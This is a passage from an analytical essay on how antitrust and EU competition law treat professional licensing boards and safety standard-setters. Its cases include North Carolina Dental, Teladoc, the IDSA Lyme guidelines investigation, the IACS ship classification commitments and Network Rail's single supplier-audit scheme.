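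The Court listed only a few fixed requirements for supervision. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure behind it, have power to veto or change it, and not be an active market participant. The supervision must also actually happen, because the possibility of review does not substitute for a decision by the state. Otherwise the test is flexible. The supervisor need not manage the board day to day, but the review must give "realistic assurance" that the restraint serves the state's policy and not merely the interests of the board's members. The same test would presumably apply to private bodies that a state appoints to verify AI systems, if AI companies controlled them.

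State officials asked for advice, and that October FTC staff (2015) published guidance on several arrangements a state might adopt.

| Arrangement | Active supervision? |
|---|---|
| A state agency examines the evidence on a proposed rule, judges its merits and gives written reasons before the rule takes effect | Yes |
| The attorney general regularly advises the board | No, because advice is not a power to veto |
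| The secretary of health sits on the board with one vote among several | No, because the secretary can be outvoted |
| An independent agency can veto the board's proposals but approves them after a cursory look | No, because the power exists only on paper |
| An independent agency checks that the board followed the proper procedure | No, because it does not consider the substance |

The staff gave the example of a rule that reserved teeth-whitening for dentists. The supervising agency would notify dentists and their competitors, and collect price data and published studies of the health risks and of the training needed to whiten teeth safely. It would hold a public hearing unless the board had already held a suitable one. It would then decide whether the rule served the legislature's aims. In a disciplinary case, the agency would review the merits afresh.

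In *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube*, the courts could concentrate on procedure, as they usually do with private standards. Under this requirement, a board qualifies for state-action immunity only if an official reviews the technical decision itself, and that official may know less about the subject than the board does. The official does not have to reach the most efficient answer, because the question is only whether the state has made the policy its own. But a state that appoints dentists because its officials do not understand dentistry still has to find someone else who knows enough to disagree with the dentists.

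### The dissent

Justice Alito, joined by Justices Scalia and Thomas, thought the case was simple because the Court had held in *Parker* that the Sherman Act does not apply to state agencies, and the board was one. States had staffed medical and dental boards with practitioners since before Congress passed the Act in 1890, and he thought the Congress of that time would not have imagined that it was interfering with them. He also pointed out that the growers in *Parker* had decisive power over the raisin programme, which was plainly designed to benefit them. If the Court had examined the programme's structure in 1943, he wrote, the case would have come out differently.

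The majority's best answer to the last point comes from *Midcal*, where the U.S. Supreme Court emphasised that in *Parker* a commission appointed by the governor had to approve the growers' proposals after public hearings. No official had approved the dental board's letters. Alito's historical argument is harder to answer, because the Congress of 1890 accepted boards of dentists and probably did not expect federal courts to inspect their membership. He also found it odd that a town, which is not sovereign, could now obtain immunity more easily than an agency of a sovereign state.

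He also had practical objections to the new test. Did a "controlling number" mean a majority, he asked, or would a minority that could block decisions be enough? He questioned whether a dentist who stopped practising during a short term on the board would count as an active market participant, and whether the result would change if the members were orthodontists who did not whiten teeth. Because industries can also capture regulators without sitting on their boards, he called the test "rather crude". He said that appointing accountants to regulate dentists would reduce self-dealing but make regulation less sensible.

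FTC staff later answered most of his questions, and chose the broad reading each time. Any board member whom the board licenses counts as an active market participant, including orthodontists and dentists who have temporarily stopped practising. It does not matter whether the governor appoints the members or the profession elects them. Market participants can also control a board without holding a majority. In one of the staff's examples, a board has four lay members and three electricians, but needs five votes to pass a regulation. Since no regulation can pass without an electrician's vote, the board needs supervision. It also needs supervision if the lay members attend but routinely defer to the electricians. These answers bind neither the courts nor the Commission itself, so a state that relies on them still takes some risk.

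### Would experts refuse to serve?

North Carolina argued that if the FTC's order stood, dedicated professionals would no longer join the boards that regulate their occupations. The board added that the prospect of money damages would deter them. This is an unusual chilling effect, because the fear is that no experts will be available to write the rules.

Kennedy accepted that this would be "some cause for concern" if true. He agreed that states may benefit from having technical experts on their agencies, and referred to a tradition of professional duty going back to the Hippocratic Oath. But he gave several reasons why the harm need not follow. The case did not involve damages, and the Court left open whether board members might be immune from them in some circumstances. States could pay for members' legal defence and cover any award against them. They could also secure immunity by expressing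 a clear policy and supervising the board. He then relied on *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), in which doctors had argued that antitrust liability would deter doctors from reviewing one another's work in hospitals. The Court had told them to take that objection to Congress.

The majority cited no data on recruitment to boards, and Alito predicted changes to their composition without estimating how many experts would decline to serve. The closest evidence comes from a survey done for another purpose. For *Foxes at the Henhouse*, Allensworth (2017) compiled a list of every state occupational licensing board in the United States and read the published minutes of more than eighty of them, about 5 per cent of the total. Vacancies were common, but they were disproportionately in seats for lay and consumer members.

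Connecticut's board for shorthand reporters had left a lay seat empty for five years. The lay members of New Jersey's court reporting board were absent so often, and their seats so often vacant, that professionals had a majority at every meeting after 2014, and sometimes the only people present were two licence-holders. If professionals had been fleeing their boards, one would expect the opposite pattern. But many of the minutes come from only a year or so after the ruling, and Allensworth did not compare recruitment before and after it. Attendance at a court reporters' board also does not show whether a surgeon or an engineer with a well-paid practice would accept the risk, and no study seems to have measured that directly.

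### Who controls the boards

Allensworth found 1,790 licensing boards, which together regulate the work of almost 30 per cent of Americans. Statutes required 1,515 of them, or 85 per cent, to have a majority of members licensed by the board itself. Counting only boards where holders of a single kind of licence had a majority, the figure was 1,239, or 69 per cent. Both counts leave out boards that professionals control in practice but not by statute. Florida's midwifery council, for example, was meant to have four licensed midwives among its nine members, but three other seats were empty between 2012 and 2014, so midwives had a majority at most meetings. On some boards, lay members cannot vote on certain questions, including who may enter the profession.

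Few states even arguably supervised these boards, according to Allensworth, so most were open to antitrust claims. She counted more than a dozen suits against thirteen boards in the two years or so after the ruling. The plaintiffs included a company that shipped veterinary medicines directly to customers in Nevada, and the online legal service LegalZoom, which sued the North Carolina State Bar. Thirteen boards are fewer than one in a hundred, so the risk to any one board is small, although a suit can be expensive for a state agency with a modest budget.

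FTC staff noted that a state could avoid the problem by making its boards purely advisory, or by appointing only people with no financial interest in the occupation. A state could also leave a board unsupervised and subject to antitrust law, which the staff thought was generally the better choice. Losing immunity does not make a board's decisions unlawful. A board may still ban deceptive advertising, suspend one incompetent electrician among several hundred, refuse a licence to an applicant who has not submitted the required diploma, or sue someone it has reason to believe is practising illegally.

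Most of the reforms that followed added a reviewer and left the boards' members in place. In Oklahoma, the governor ordered boards in 2015 to submit many of their non-rulemaking decisions to the attorney general. Georgia gave its governor power to review board rules in 2016, and in 2017 Mississippi set up a commission of the governor, the attorney general and the secretary of state to review new ones. The National Law Review described another state's arrangement, in which a commissioner had fifteen days to declare a board's decision "proposed" and could then change or reject it. This probably works when the commissioner uses the power. If she lets the fifteen days pass without studying the decision, the state has only the potential for supervision, which the Supreme Court said was not enough. The commissioner at the time was also a medical doctor, which could be a problem if a doctors' board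 had licensed her.

According to the law firm Venable's *Antitrust Immunity for State Licensing Boards*, supervision must cover the particular acts that displace competition, and overseeing a board's staffing, contracts and finances is not enough.

On Allensworth's evidence, the ruling does not seem to have driven experts off the boards or ended self-regulation. In a later interview with Freakonomics, she still described boards as mostly made up of working members of the profession, who take a few days off each year to "moonlight as their own regulators". Her book *The Licensing Racket*, as Vanderbilt Law School summarises it, argues that boards raise barriers to entry over time and resist competition on their professional turf. For example, cosmetology boards tried to bring African-style hair braiding under their control as it became popular.

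### Teladoc and the in-person rule

The dental board had little evidence that teeth-whitening kiosks were dangerous. The Texas Medical Board's dispute with Teladoc, a company whose doctors treat patients by telephone and video, involved a rule with a more plausible medical purpose. As Allensworth describes it, the rule required doctors to meet patients in person before establishing a relationship with them. A doctor who cannot feel a patient's abdomen or listen to her chest may miss something, or may prescribe antibiotics as a precaution. But the rule also prevented Teladoc from offering cheap care to Texans who lived far from a doctor or were too ill to travel, and it protected doctors who saw patients in person from competition.

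Teladoc sued the board's members, most of whom were doctors, in April 2015, two months after the dental ruling. In May, before the new rule took effect, a federal judge in Austin issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the board from enforcing it. He thought Teladoc was likely to succeed under the rule of reason because the new rule would raise prices and reduce access, and the board had offered mostly anecdotes about harm to patients. In December he refused to dismiss the antitrust claim. The board had argued that the courts and the legislature already supervised it, but the judge found this supervision inadequate because neither reviewed whether the board's rules were good policy. The law firm Jones Day reported the December decision, along with the FTC guidance, as one of the early consequences of *North Carolina Dental*.

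The board appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. The Justice Department and the FTC filed a brief arguing that the board could not appeal at such an early stage, and that in any case it lacked supervision. In October 2016 the board dropped the appeal, so no higher court ruled on it. In May 2017 Texas enacted a law that lets doctors establish a relationship with a new patient remotely and holds them to the same standard of care as in person. Teladoc then ended the suit.

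Part of this looks like a chilling effect. The board retreated after the threat of antitrust liability, although nobody had proved that remote diagnosis was as safe as an in-person visit. A preliminary injunction rests on a court's prediction about who will win and does not settle the medical question. A board with less money than Texas's might have abandoned the rule as soon as Teladoc sued.

There is more evidence that the case removed a protectionist rule. The board defended its position for about eighteen months rather than withdrawing out of caution, so it had ample opportunity to produce clinical data, and most other states already allowed doctors to treat new patients remotely. The legislature, not the court, made the final decision about medicine in Texas. It kept the standard of care, which protected patients, and dropped the part of the policy that excluded competitors. Antitrust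 law could not have overturned the in-person requirement if the legislature had written it into the statute. The suit therefore transferred a clinical decision from doctors to elected politicians, who are less expert than the board but can be voted out. That is an improvement when the experts' evidence is weak, but it would be a worse outcome for a well-supported rule that voters found inconvenient.

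### The courts of appeals since 2015

A later case, *Veritext v. Bonin* (2018), concerned a Louisiana law that forbids court reporters to take depositions for a litigant with whom they have a continuing contract. The state board of court reporters had begun to use the law against companies that offered discounts to frequent customers. Veritext, a national court-reporting company, sued the board's members. The Fifth Circuit revived its antitrust claim and held that the members did not have state-action immunity, because they had not shown that state officials supervised the board's enforcement. The statute itself was immune, but the board had discretion over how to enforce it, so its enforcement needed supervision. Under the FTC staff's approach, a board is safer if it carries out a restriction that leaves it no discretion.

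Lawsuits by SmileDirectClub, which sold teeth aligners by post, led to two more rulings. In Georgia, the company challenged a dental board rule that required a dentist to be on the premises when staff scanned a customer's teeth. The governor had certified his approval of the rule under the state's new review law, but the trial judge still let the antitrust claim proceed. In 2021, the full Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit held that the board members could not appeal that decision until the case was over. This could add to the chilling effect, because a board entitled to immunity may have to pay for years of fact-finding before an appeals court recognizes that immunity. In *Sulitzer v. Tippins* (2022), the Ninth Circuit revived a claim that members of California's dental board had used an investigation to harass the company. The court declined to give regulators special protection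 from an inference that they had agreed to harm a competitor.

Boards can also win without immunity. In *Petrie v. Virginia Board of Medicine* (2016), a chiropractor disciplined by the board lost in the Fourth Circuit because she had not shown that her punishment harmed competition rather than just her. Private plaintiffs who want money must also contend with the Eleventh Amendment, which generally bars private suits against a state in federal court and often covers its agencies too. They therefore usually sue the board's members and ask for an order against future enforcement, as Teladoc did. Such an order can end a rule, but it does not by itself make the members pay damages.

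## The Lyme disease guidelines: an antitrust investigation of medical advice

In November 2006 Connecticut's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal, opened an antitrust investigation of the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA), a professional society of doctors and scientists, over its advice on Lyme disease. The society had only published guidelines, and it had no official powers like those North Carolina gave its dental board. It settled in 2008, and in 2010 a new panel upheld every recommendation. The case is an unusually direct test of the chilling effect, because the society had good evidence for its main conclusion and left a record of what it did next.

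### The medical dispute

Lyme disease is a bacterial infection spread by ticks. It typically causes a fever, a rash, headaches and swollen joints, and a few weeks of antibiotics cure many patients. Others still have pain, fatigue or poor concentration months later. A minority of doctors, represented by the International Lyme and Associated Diseases Society (ILADS), believe that the infection often persists in these patients. They call the condition chronic Lyme disease and may prescribe antibiotics for months, often intravenously.

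Fourteen experts wrote IDSA's guidelines, which the society published in October 2006. The guidelines found "no convincing biologic evidence" that symptomatic infection persists after the recommended treatment, and they advised against antibiotics for subjective symptoms lasting more than six months. A disclaimer on the first page called the guidelines voluntary and left the final decision to the patient's doctor.

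### How medical advice could restrain trade

Insurers cited the guidelines when they refused to pay for long courses of antibiotics. Blumenthal complained that the guidelines reduced the options of doctors and patients "in ways that can sanction insurance company decisions to deny coverage" (quoted in The Newtown Bee, *Blumenthal Investigating IDSA's Lyme Disease Guidelines*).

Patient groups had brought Blumenthal the theory. Johnson and Stricker (2010) defend it most fully in *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*. They were not neutral, since both sat on the board of ILADS and Lorraine Johnson had helped an antitrust lawyer develop the theory and present it to Blumenthal. They treated a guideline as a kind of product standard. Doctors with different approaches to Lyme disease compete for patients, and IDSA's members were on one side of that competition. Hospitals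 and licensing boards relied on the society's experts, some of whom testified against doctors who departed from the guidelines. Johnson and Stricker argued that because such a standard replaces choices patients and doctors would otherwise make, the people writing it must follow a fair and open process.

Connecticut Attorney General Richard Blumenthal concluded that the guideline process was flawed. According to his office's *Attorney General's Investigation Reveals Flawed Lyme Disease Guideline Process* (2008), several panel members had financial interests in drug companies, diagnostic tests, patents or consulting work for insurers. The Infectious Diseases Society of America had also cited the American Academy of Neurology's Lyme guidelines as independent support, although it knew that the two panels shared several members, including their chairmen.

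IDSA denied the charges. Its president wrote in *From the President*, a column for members, that the panel had weighed all the evidence, including the evidence for long-term treatment. He also said that no infectious diseases doctor stood to gain from advising against long-term antibiotics, and that insurers made their own decisions about coverage.

The theory's weakest point was that the panel had no obvious gain from its advice. When the Justice Department sued the American Bar Association in 1995 over its accreditation of law schools, the motive was plain, because professors helped to apply standards that took account of professors' salaries. The association settled and agreed to stop using salary data. By contrast, specialists who tell patients that they need no more treatment are giving up work. Johnson and Stricker answered that a narrow definition of the disease can make a vaccine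 look more effective, that compulsory laboratory tests help patent owners, and that refusing treatment saves insurers money. Blumenthal's announcement named no panel member and gave no sums, so it did not show that any of these possible motives had shaped the advice.

### Would the case have succeeded in court?

Kraemer and Gostin (2009) thought an antitrust case against IDSA would have failed. Their commentary in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, *Science, Politics, and Values*, argued that under the rule of reason a challenger would have to show that IDSA had substantial market power and that the harm to competition outweighed the benefit to patients. They doubted that IDSA had such power, because doctors and insurers could ignore the guidelines. They thought it impossible to show that the harm outweighed the benefit, because in their view the advice was sound.

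Their main precedent was *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989). Eye surgeons sued after the academy called radial keratotomy, an operation for short sight, "experimental". The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ruled for the academy, which had not stopped its members from performing the operation. A year later, in *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, the same court upheld an order against the association, whose ethics code had discouraged doctors from working with chiropractors. IDSA's guidelines look much more like the academy's opinion than the association's boycott, although its members' testimony against rival doctors gave Blumenthal a further argument.

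Kraemer and Gostin went further and proposed that a society cannot restrain trade improperly if its work follows the weight of the science. Connecticut courts might have disagreed. They take guidance from federal antitrust decisions, and in the plastic conduit case the federal appeals court that covers Connecticut had refused to accept scientific evidence as a separate defence. But that case involved a packed vote, and nobody accused IDSA of breaking its process so crudely.

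### The settlement

The society settled in April 2008 without admitting fault. It paid no damages, and the guidelines stayed in force while a new panel of eight to twelve people reviewed them. Most of the settlement's terms addressed a specific finding from Blumenthal's investigation.

| What Blumenthal said had happened | What the settlement required |
|---|---|
| The society did not check panel members for conflicts before appointing them | An outside ethicist screens the new panel |
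| The chairman chose like-minded members without the oversight committee's formal approval | Open applications, with nobody from the 2006 panel |
| The society told doctors with other views that the panel was full, then enlarged it | A public hearing, broadcast live, with a list of speakers agreed with Blumenthal's office |
| An earlier panel removed a dissenting member to reach "consensus" | A vote on each recommendation, with 75 per cent needed to keep it |

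Blumenthal said that his investigation had always been about the guideline process, "not the science". *Ticked Off*, an article for Connecticut lawyers by Pollack and Collyer, described it the same way. But the settlement also put the medical content at issue, because it made a panel vote again on every recommendation, and on a panel of eight, three doubters could force a revision. Blumenthal had also faulted the chairman for "a bias regarding the existence of chronic Lyme". By that standard, any expert who has already reached a conclusion on the main question is biased.

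According to the society's president, the investigation took nearly two years and cost the society "nearly half a million dollars". Kraemer and Gostin put its legal expenses at more than a quarter of a million dollars. The larger figure may include other costs, but either amount would be a serious expense for a small society. Blumenthal sought no money, like the public enforcers whom the Federal Trade Commission defended in 2010, but the society still bore this expense even though no court had found it at fault. An elected attorney general can also gain politically from such an investigation, and Connecticut had the highest rate of reported Lyme disease in the country.

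### The review panel

Blumenthal's office and the society together chose the ethicist, Howard Brody of the University of Texas Medical Branch. One of the panel's nine members resigned because of illness in his family, leaving eight. The panel met sixteen times, received submissions from about 150 people and organisations, and heard eighteen speakers on 30 July 2009. The speakers included Johnson, Stricker and Gary Wormser, who had chaired the 2006 panel.

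The *Final Report of the Lyme Disease Review Panel* (Lantos, Charini and colleagues, 2010) concluded that every recommendation was medically and scientifically justified. The panel voted 8–0 on all but one, which passed 7–1. On long-term antibiotics, the panel relied on randomised placebo-controlled trials, which had found little benefit and considerable risk, including blood infections from intravenous lines. The panel also read many reports of patients who had improved on antibiotics. It considered these useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for testing them, because they have no comparison group and some of the patients may never have had Lyme disease.

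The panel's voting caused a dispute. The panel first asked whether to recommend that any recommendation be revised. A footnote in IDSA's *Final Report of the Lyme Disease Review Panel* (2010) acknowledges that the panel voted again after hearing from Blumenthal's office, this time on whether each recommendation was justified. Johnson and Stricker explained that the question mattered because a 4–4 tie forces a change if keeping a recommendation takes 75 per cent of the votes, but leaves the text alone if changing it takes 75 per cent.

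The panel split evenly on a passage in the guidelines' summary that required laboratory tests to confirm Lyme disease in patients with symptoms beyond the characteristic rash. The panel treated the passage as a statement rather than a recommendation, so the 75 per cent rule did not apply. Johnson and Stricker called this an apparent attempt to manipulate the vote. Their complaint is reasonable, but the passage concerned diagnosis, and the recommendations on long-term antibiotics passed easily under the 75 per cent rule.

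Johnson and Stricker also objected to the conflict rule. The settlement treated financial interests above $10,000 as a possible source of bias, and Brody applied this to income from treating Lyme disease. They said that this excluded most doctors who specialised in long-term treatment, while IDSA members could judge their own society's work, with a former president as chair. A doctor who earns a living from a disputed treatment has a stake in it, but excluding doctors with that stake also excluded most of the people who disagreed with the guidelines. Courts look for both independence and balance in private standard-setting, and here the two conflicted.

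### Political interference or a repaired process

Kraemer and Gostin saw the case as an elected official using the law against a scientific conclusion he disliked. They noted that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health agreed with IDSA about long-term antibiotics. They added that the committee behind ILADS's rival guidelines had included the president of a company that made an alternative Lyme test, a conflict the guidelines did not disclose. But they exaggerated when they wrote that political leaders had "sued" the society, since Blumenthal had investigated it and settled.

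Johnson and Stricker thought the guideline process was flawed and that only antitrust law had provided a way to challenge it, because a panel owes no legal duty of care to patients it never meets. They stressed that 38 of the 71 recommendations rested on expert opinion, the weakest grade of evidence, which gave the choice of panel members more influence over the result. This is a good argument for balanced panels in general, but it has little bearing on the recommendation at the centre of the dispute. That recommendation was supported by trials, though Johnson and Stricker thought them too small and poorly designed.

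The review partly supports both accounts. Its result suggests that the alleged faults had not distorted the advice on antibiotics, which makes the investigation look like a large expense that only confirmed correct advice. But the society could have avoided much of the trouble by screening its panel in advance and explaining why it rejected the opposing evidence. If the science had been less settled, the same faults could have changed the advice without anyone noticing.

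### The patients' lawsuit

In November 2017 a group of patients filed a lawsuit in Texas against IDSA, several health insurers and seven doctors. They alleged that the insurers had paid the doctors large consulting fees to write false guidelines, in breach of the Sherman Act and federal racketeering law. The insurers settled between 2019 and 2021, and the patients dropped the racketeering claims.

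In *Torrey v. Infectious Diseases Society of America* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas ended the antitrust claim against the society before trial. The patients relied partly on Blumenthal's 2008 announcement, which IDSA called inadmissible hearsay. They also showed that three doctors had worked as experts for insurance companies. IDSA replied that these were disability and malpractice insurers, and the judge considered such work irrelevant to a claim about payments from health insurers. He rejected the claim for lack of evidence of a conspiracy, so he did not need to rule on whether long-term antibiotics work. According to Pillsbury, the law firm that defended IDSA, the patients did not appeal that ruling.

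They did appeal the dismissal of a later claim that the guidelines misrepresented the facts. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held in *Torrey v. Infectious Diseases Society of America* (Duncan, 2023) that the disputed statements were medical opinions and could not support such a claim. It contrasted them with an earlier case in which the court had allowed an injunction against a company that repeated scientific claims in advertisements aimed at customers.

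This part of the ruling concerned deception, which is separate from antitrust. The Federal Trade Commission enforces both kinds of law, because the section of its statute that it used against the dental board also forbids deceptive practices. An agency that accused a medical society of deceiving patients would not have to prove market power or an agreement among competitors. It would have to show that the advice was misleading, so a court would have to address the medical question directly. The Fifth Circuit's decision does not bind an agency using a consumer protection statute, but a society would cite it.

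### What the society did next

IDSA did not withdraw or soften its advice, but it took fourteen years to replace the 2006 guidelines, compared with six for the previous version. The delay could reflect caution after the investigation, but the 2010 panel had found no need for changes, and the next edition was a much larger project. That edition, *2020 Guidelines for the Prevention, Diagnosis and Treatment of Lyme Disease* (Lantos, Rumbaugh and colleagues, 2020), was a joint work of IDSA, the American Academy of Neurology and the American College of Rheumatology, so the neurologists no longer appeared as a separate source of support.

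The three societies invited public comments on a draft and included patient representatives on the panel. They kept the disputed advice against further antibiotics for patients who have lasting, nonspecific symptoms but no objective sign of infection. The investigation may not be the only reason the procedure became more open, because many American medical societies tightened their rules on guidelines during those years.

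John Halperin, who had helped write the 2006 guidelines, also helped write the 2020 ones and was a defendant in the Texas suit when they appeared. Evidently neither he nor Paul Lantos, who went from the review panel to leading the new guidelines, was frightened off. But experts who stay are easier to find than those who turn down an invitation. IDSA was also a large society with the support of federal health agencies. A smaller society, or one facing a less clear-cut medical question, might have changed its advice to end the investigation.

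Other societies took the threat seriously. The Council of Medical Specialty Societies (2023) filed a brief for IDSA in the Texas appeal, supported by 26 of its members. The case also burdened individuals more than its outcome suggests. The Hospitalist reported that Leonard Sigal, one of the seven doctors, had only reviewed the guidelines and suggested a few grammatical changes. He spent about four years as a defendant, not knowing whether he would owe millions of dollars. IDSA won $43,940 in costs from the patients, which did not include its lawyers' fees.

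## Ship classification and railway supplier approval: safety schemes in Europe

Connecticut's investigation ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether competition law reached the Lyme guidelines. The EU courts have ruled on the same question for several bodies that write professional or safety rules. They ask whether the body was engaged in economic activity and, if so, whether its rule restricts competition more than its purpose requires. Two cases, about ships and railways, show how this works when everyone accepts that the rules protect lives and the dispute is over who may help make or apply them.

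### When a rule-maker is an undertaking

EU competition law treats a body as an undertaking if it engages in economic activity, meaning that it offers goods or services on a market, regardless of its legal status or funding. The Court of Justice assesses each of a body's activities separately. In *MOTOE* (2008), a Greek motoring club organised motorcycle races and sold advertising for them, and Greek law gave it a say in whether anyone else could hold a race. The Court held that this public power did not stop the club from being an undertaking in its commercial activities. It also held that Greece could not give a race organiser such power over rival organisers without restrictions, obligations and review.

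A body that only carries out a public task is less exposed to competition law. In *SELEX* (2009), a manufacturer of air traffic control equipment complained about technical standards prepared by Eurocontrol, an intergovernmental organisation for air safety. The Court held that Eurocontrol was not an undertaking when it prepared them, because the work was part of its public task.

Professional bodies, by contrast, usually count as associations of undertakings because their members sell services. Portugal's order of chartered accountants, the OTOC, was a public-law body that every chartered accountant had to join. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-1/12 Ordem dos Técnicos Oficiais de Contas* (2013) describes its training rules. Accountants had to earn an average of 35 credits a year, including 12 from short courses that only the OTOC could teach. Other organisations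 could offer longer courses, but they had to pay a fee and apply to the OTOC for approval at least three months ahead. The OTOC's own longer courses needed no approval.

Portugal's competition authority fined the OTOC in 2010 over its rules on compulsory training. The OTOC replied that the law obliged it to set up that training. The Court of Justice held that this obligation did not take the rules outside Article 101, in so far as they were "attributable to it alone". The legislature had required training, but the OTOC had chosen to reserve a third of the market for itself.

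The state can take such rules outside Article 101 if it keeps control of them. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court explained that a professional body's rules remain the state's own if the state defines the public-interest criteria and essential principles they must follow and keeps the power to decide in the last resort. The Court also considered that the Dutch Bar, the body in that case, was governed by lawyers elected by other lawyers, and that no law required them to follow specified public-interest criteria. American courts similarly check who controls a licensing board and whether the state actively supervises it.

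### Restrictions that serve a legitimate aim

The rules of an association of undertakings are not automatically unlawful. Jan Wouters, a Dutch lawyer, wanted to work in partnership with accountants at Arthur Andersen, but the Dutch Bar forbade such partnerships. The Court of Justice accepted that the ban restricted competition, since a joint firm could have offered clients both legal and accounting advice. It still found no breach, because lawyers must be independent and keep their clients' secrets, and Dutch accountants had no comparable duty of secrecy.

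Under the *Wouters* test, a court considers the aims of a rule, whether its restrictive effects are inherent in pursuing those aims, and whether the rule goes further than necessary. The Court left the Dutch Bar some room for judgement, asking whether it could reasonably have considered its ban on partnerships between lawyers and accountants necessary. It did not treat the ban as excessive merely because other member states allowed such partnerships. In *Meca-Medina* (2006) the Court applied the same reasoning to Olympic anti-doping rules.

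This defence has no exact American equivalent. In *Professional Engineers*, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to weigh public safety against competition. The defence is also easier to use than the exemption in Article 101(3), because the body relying on it does not have to prove an economic benefit or that consumers receive a fair share of it. The treaty does not mention the defence, and the law blog Competition Bulletin (2013) called it an "unwritten exemption" that cut across the wording of Article 101(1). The Court of Justice also applied the test in the OTOC's case, but the training rules appeared to fail it. The OTOC could have protected quality by letting other bodies teach the courses and monitoring them against clear, non-discriminatory criteria.

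On 21 December 2023 the Court limited the defence in two judgments about sport. *European Superleague* concerned a football competition that twelve leading clubs announced in 2021. FIFA and UEFA, the world and European football federations, required their prior approval for new competitions and threatened to exclude clubs and players who took part. In *International Skating Union*, speed skaters risked lifetime bans for entering events that the union had not authorised. The federations ran competitions themselves, so they were judging applications from their own rivals.

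The Court held that *Wouters* does not apply to conduct that by its very nature harms competition (a restriction "by object"). It put the federations' approval rules in this category because no transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate criteria limited how they used their power. A body in that position can still seek exemption under Article 101(3), but it must prove economic benefits, which *Wouters* does not require.

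Suppose an association of ladder makers requires its members' ladders to pass a load test. If the test excludes some designs, the association can argue that the exclusion is inherent in preventing falls. If the members also agree on ladder prices to fund the testing, they cannot use *Wouters* to defend the prices, even if the tests prevent many falls. After the 2023 judgments, the association might also lose the defence for the test itself if it refuses rivals' ladders without published criteria.

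### Who may write the rules for ships

A classification society publishes technical rules for the design and construction of ships, and checks each ship during construction and at intervals afterwards. EU member states also rely on these societies to inspect ships and certify their safety under international conventions, according to a European Parliament summary of the 2009 directive on ship inspection.

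Ten of the largest societies belonged to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) in 2009. They agreed on minimum requirements, including common structural rules for double-hull oil tankers and bulk carriers. Each member put these into its own rules and could set stricter ones. Membership had commercial value because a standard clause in cargo insurance applied the agreed rates mainly to ships classed by an IACS member.

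The European Commission's *Commission paves way for more competition in ship classification market* (2009) describes the Commission's concern that IACS might have shut out other classification societies by refusing them membership, excluding them from its technical working groups, and withholding the background documents to its technical resolutions. Without those documents, a society could read that a hull plate had to be a certain thickness but might not know why, so it would struggle to explain the rule to a shipbuilder or judge whether a new design made it unnecessary.

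IACS offered changes, and on 14 October 2009 the Commission made them legally binding for five years. IACS's *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification* contains the text of the commitments.

- Membership became a single class with ten published criteria, such as having enough surveyors of its own for its fleet and being independent of shipowners and shipbuilders. IACS had to check existing members against the same criteria every three years.
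- Outside certification bodies took over the quality audits that IACS had carried out itself, and non-members could ask for the same audit.
- Non-member societies could comment on all new technical work and join any working group, with the same information and the same right to speak as members.
- IACS had to publish its technical resolutions and background documents for everyone at the same time as for members, and let other societies copy the resolutions into their own rules without paying.

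An applicant that met every criterion except a record of contributing to IACS's technical work could join at once but could not vote for the first three years. Members still made the initial decision on each application, on the advice of three members of IACS's governing council. An applicant could then appeal to an independent board whose adjudicators had technical or legal expertise and no business, personal or family links to any member or past applicant. Societies could also go to the board if IACS shut them out of a working group or withheld a document.

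Under these rights, the chairman of a working group had to summarise everyone's views, including those of outsiders, but only the IACS members in the group decided what to recommend. IACS could also ask to restrict outsiders' participation if it was unduly harming the groups' efficiency or quality. This seems a reasonable compromise for technical work, since a small society may know something useful about hulls without having the staff to share responsibility for the whole rulebook.

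The Commission did not find that IACS had broken the law or assess any of the hull rules. If IACS broke its promises, however, the Commission could fine it up to 10 per cent of its turnover without proving any breach of competition law. IACS had mainly argued that cooperation among its members made shipping safer. According to Agence Europe's *Commission accepts IACS' pledges on ship classification* (2009), IACS welcomed the decision as allowing it to continue that work. The work did continue, and the Indian, Croatian and Polish registers joined as full members in 2010 and 2011. The case therefore provides little evidence of a chilling effect. But IACS paid no damages, and it could comply without changing any safety requirements.

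### One approval scheme for the railway

Network Rail, a public company, owns most of Britain's main railway lines. Companies that send workers onto the track or run machinery there must first pass an audit of their safety management. Network Rail accepted audits from only one scheme, the Railway Industry Supplier Qualification Scheme (RISQS), which belongs to the non-profit Rail Safety and Standards Board. This rule covered about 1,500 suppliers that sponsored some 175,000 trackside workers, and about 150 more that operated machinery. It applied even to suppliers that had no contract with Network Rail.

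Achilles, a company that audits suppliers in many industries, had run RISQS or its predecessor since 1997. In 2016 the board put the work out to tender in two parts. Achilles broke the tender rules by making its price for one part depend on winning the other. It was disqualified from the first part and withdrew from the second. Two other companies took over in May 2018, and Achilles asked Network Rail to recognise its own rival scheme. Network Rail refused, and Achilles sued.

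The Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist British court, ruled for Achilles in *Achilles Information Limited v Network Rail Infrastructure Limited* (2019). British law then required the Tribunal to follow EU case law. Network Rail argued that it was regulating safety on the track, not selling anything. The Tribunal replied that controlling access to the track was an essential part of running the railway, which is an economic activity. The suppliers had also accepted the access rules, and that was enough to make them agreements between undertakings.

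Both sides accepted that the audits saved lives. At Potters Bar in 2002, seven people died after a contractor failed to maintain a set of points, and Network Rail was later fined £3 million. At Tebay in 2004, a runaway trailer with defective brakes killed four railway workers. Achilles had audited the company that operated the trailer, but the audit did not cover the trailer. The official inquiry was concerned that the audit's scope was unclear. Network Rail's witnesses, who included the Chief Inspector of Railways, cited Tebay as evidence that confusion over audits can endanger workers, and the Tribunal agreed with them on that point.

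But Network Rail had to justify excluding every other auditor, not the audits themselves. The Tribunal asked whether the safety aims would be impossible to achieve if Network Rail also recognised other competent auditors, and it examined each alleged benefit of a single scheme.

| Network Rail's argument | The Tribunal's answer |
|---|---|
| Different auditors would apply the standards differently | Network Rail can hold them all to the same published standards and monitor them |
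| Suppliers would choose the most lenient auditor | Monitoring would keep every auditor above the required level |
| A supplier might pass one audit and fail another | Network Rail would learn of the failure and could refuse the supplier until it had put the problem right |
| Safety records would be spread over several computer systems | A rival scheme can be required to link its system to RISQS, and to test the link at its own expense |
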